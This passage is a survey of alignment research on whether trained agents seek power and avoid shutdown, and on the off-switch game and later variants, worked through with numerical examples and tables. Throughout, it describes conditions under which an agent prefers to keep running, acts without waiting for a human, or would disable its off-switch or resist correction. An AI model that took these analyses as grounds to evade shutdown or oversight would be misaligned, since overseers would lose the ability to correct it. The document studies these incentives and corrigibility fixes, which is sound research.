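Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to bring training into the argument by considering all the goals that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

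Suppose the agent learns one of these goals at random and then faces a new situation in which it can shut down. It receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can visit some other states repeatedly. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must be higher than that of any state the agent can revisit often enough. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of one of these states makes it better to keep running. If there are n such states, avoiding shutdown is better under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, or 90 per cent when n is 9.

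Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, every goal consistent with training is equally likely, rewards are never negative, the agent cares enough about later rewards, the numbers of states and actions are finite, and the agent cannot return to any state it saw in training. The argument depends most on the assumption of equal likelihood, which may fail if training favours some consistent goals over others. The swap must also leave the training behaviour optimal, which it does if the agent could not have reached the new states during training. Otherwise, moving a large reward to one of them could make a different action best in training.

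A softmax agent eventually visits every state it can reach, so with unlimited training this argument would apply only to states missing from the training environment. In practice, the argument also applies to states the agent visits too rarely to learn about.

#### Turner's later criticism

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) no longer saw trained systems as reward maximisers and regretted spending thousands of hours on the power-seeking theorems. In common training methods, the reward determines how each update changes the network, but this does not imply that the network represents the reward or tries to increase it. Turner saw no good evidence that future language models would threaten humanity unless instructed to pursue some large-scale task, but still worried about misuse, competitive pressure to automate decisions, and people deliberately turning models into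 agents.

Replies to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* disputed how widely its criticism applies. Several commenters pointed out that some systems optimise reward directly, such as game-playing programs that search through future moves, though Turner disagreed about one of them, AlphaZero. When another commenter asked about training a capable model for a very long time on the outcomes of its actions, Turner agreed that this could well produce an agent with broad aims and would be more dangerous than pretraining alone. The criticism mainly concerned models with only light reinforcement learning, but developers now use much more of it to train models to reason.

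#### Goals, actions and degrees of power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) separates the claim that power is useful for most goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. It argues that the first claim often doesn't help to predict behaviour, because in many situations no option clearly gives more power than the others. That claim is more likely to help if agents have the chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

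Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money is useful for most of a person's goals, but most people would not rob a bank for it, because they also value other things. Thorstad notes that Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open but only conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources at others' expense.

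Thorstad also challenges the counting of states. If a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, the theorem implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions. In the Pac-Man example, if going left led to a choice of 98 harmless outcomes, an exact maximiser would go left for 98 per cent of reward functions. If we reply that a sensible agent would value all these states alike, we can no longer infer much about shutdown from the number of states either.

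This resembles the problem of copied actions in coordination games, where the result depends on how one divides the possibilities. Adding copies of an outcome makes that outcome better for a soft-optimal agent with an entropy bonus, but not for an exact maximiser with a fixed reward function. If all 100 outcomes have the same reward, the soft-optimal agent enters Dreamland 98 per cent of the time at every temperature.

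Thorstad's final objection is that what an agent would do with rearranged values is little evidence of what it will do with its own. Someone who helps an old woman across the street is not lucky to have avoided the reverse values, under which robbing her would be good. Similarly, an agent trained on reasonably good data may be very unlikely to end up with most rearrangements of its values. This is a strong objection to treating all rearrangements as equally likely. Thorstad's evidence that training works well enough is weaker. It includes a chatbot's refusal, when asked, to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, but a model's answer to such a question may differ from what it does as an agent.

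### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. Its plan is worth U to the human, and shutdown is worth 0. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the plan or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot believes that U is 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A perfectly rational human allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.9.

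Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than acting immediately or shutting itself down. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. This depends on the human's decision carrying information about U. If the robot were switched off at random, waiting would be a mixture of acting and shutting down, and could not beat the better of the two.

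Now suppose the human makes a softmax choice at temperature T. The probability of the right decision is

q = 1/(1 + exp(−1/T)),

so waiting is worth 0.9q − 0.1(1 − q) = q − 0.1. This exceeds 0.8 only if q is above 0.9, which requires T to be below 1/log 9, or about 0.455. At higher temperatures, a robot that maximises expected value acts without asking.

More generally, if the robot believes the plan is good with probability p above one half, it waits exactly when q exceeds p, which means the human is more likely than the robot to be right about the plan.

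| Robot's confidence in the plan | Advantage of waiting for a rational human | Robot waits if the human's T is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.455 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.218 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.145 |
| 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 0.072 |
| 1 | 0 | no positive temperature |

The required temperature falls slowly as confidence rises, because a softmax human's error rate falls exponentially in 1/T. It also depends on the stakes. If a bad plan had a probability of 0.001 but were worth −100, the boundary would again be about 0.455, because the expected harm from bad plans would still be 0.1 and the human would almost never allow one.

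Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also treat the case in which the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(override),

where π′(U) is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the plan as U rises, and an override is a decision against the robot's own best guess. Uncertainty therefore favours waiting, and a confident robot has more to lose from a mistaken override. If μ is zero, the robot has no best guess to protect, and waiting is better at every finite temperature.

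The researchers do not think a robot should always defer to people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not let the child switch it off. Designers also cannot just make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then struggle to choose useful plans. In their simulations, this loss of usefulness is greater when the robot has more plans to choose from.

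### Strict advantages and ties

A robot that is certain its plan is good gets 1 from acting at once and q from waiting. If the human is perfectly rational (T = 0), q is 1 and the options tie, so a robot that maximises exactly may defer. At any positive T, q is below 1 and waiting is strictly worse, so the robot never defers.

The uncertain robot's strict advantage of 0.1 survives small errors by the human, because they change the value of waiting only slightly. But even a tiny error can break the certain robot's tie. A proof that deferring is *an* optimal choice for an exact maximiser therefore gives much weaker assurance than a proof that it is the *only* one.

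At T = 0.1, however, the certain robot loses only 0.000045 by waiting. This loss breaks the tie for an exact maximiser but barely affects the choices of a robot that also uses softmax. In the next table, both players have the same temperature.

| T | Uncertain robot waits (confidence 0.9) | Certain robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 50% |

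As the human's temperature T and the robot's temperature fall together, the uncertain robot almost always waits, while the certain robot becomes equally likely to wait or act. This happens because the certain robot's expected loss from waiting shrinks exponentially in 1/T, much faster than its temperature. It would act at once nearly every time only if its temperature were far below exp(−1/T).

Even when waiting is strictly better, the robot waits reliably only if the advantage is large relative to its noise. With a rational human and a confidence of 0.999, waiting is better by only 0.001, so a softmax robot at T = 0.1 would still act immediately almost half the time.

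### Disputed assumptions and later versions

The off-switch game assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human are accurate. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites an objection by Ryan Carey that a robot with a wrong prior about the human's values or rationality may resist correction even in this framework. In the example above, suppose the human's temperature is 0.2 and the true probability that the plan is good is 0.9. Waiting is then worth 0.893 on average. A robot that believes the probability is 0.999 acts at once and gets 0.8 on average. A robot that has the right probability but wrongly believes the human's temperature is 0.5 also acts at once.

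Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note as another limitation that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could disable the switch, learn without any loss of utility whether the plan is good, and then decide, it would get 0.9, which is more than it gets by deferring to any human who sometimes errs.

Others question the softmax model of the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls softmax errors and normally distributed beliefs typically unrealistic, and solves the game for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error. The robot's best choice then depends on five statistics. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a version close to the example above, but fixes the probability that the human acts rationally, so the human's error rate doesn't depend on the stakes. Suppose a good plan gains as much as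 a bad one loses. As that amount grows, a softmax human becomes more reliable, and even a robot that is 99 per cent confident in its plan waits once the amount is large enough. The same robot never waits for a human who is right 95 per cent of the time whatever the amount.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, have the human communicate preferences to the robot, and consider several kinds of bounded rationality. They again find that the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. They also allow for messages that reduce the sender's payoff and for options that the human cannot compare. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown command to a game of this kind. The aim is a robot that neither blocks nor causes its own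 shutdown, and otherwise does its job.

A perfectly rational human might still stop a good plan if they cannot see what the robot sees, so waiting could lead to a worse outcome even without noise. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds on a version of the off-switch game by Garber and colleagues in which each player makes private observations. The paper gives the robot a small set of separate utilities intended to guarantee that the robot accepts correction, rather than relying on its uncertainty.

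*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps, with the original game as a special case. The incentive to ask comes from rewards that the agent learns rather than from doubt about what the human wants. *The Veto Variable* describes a related proposal by Paul Christiano, in which training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make deference stable. If such training gives deferring a clear advantage, small errors would not remove that advantage, even in an agent certain of its goal.
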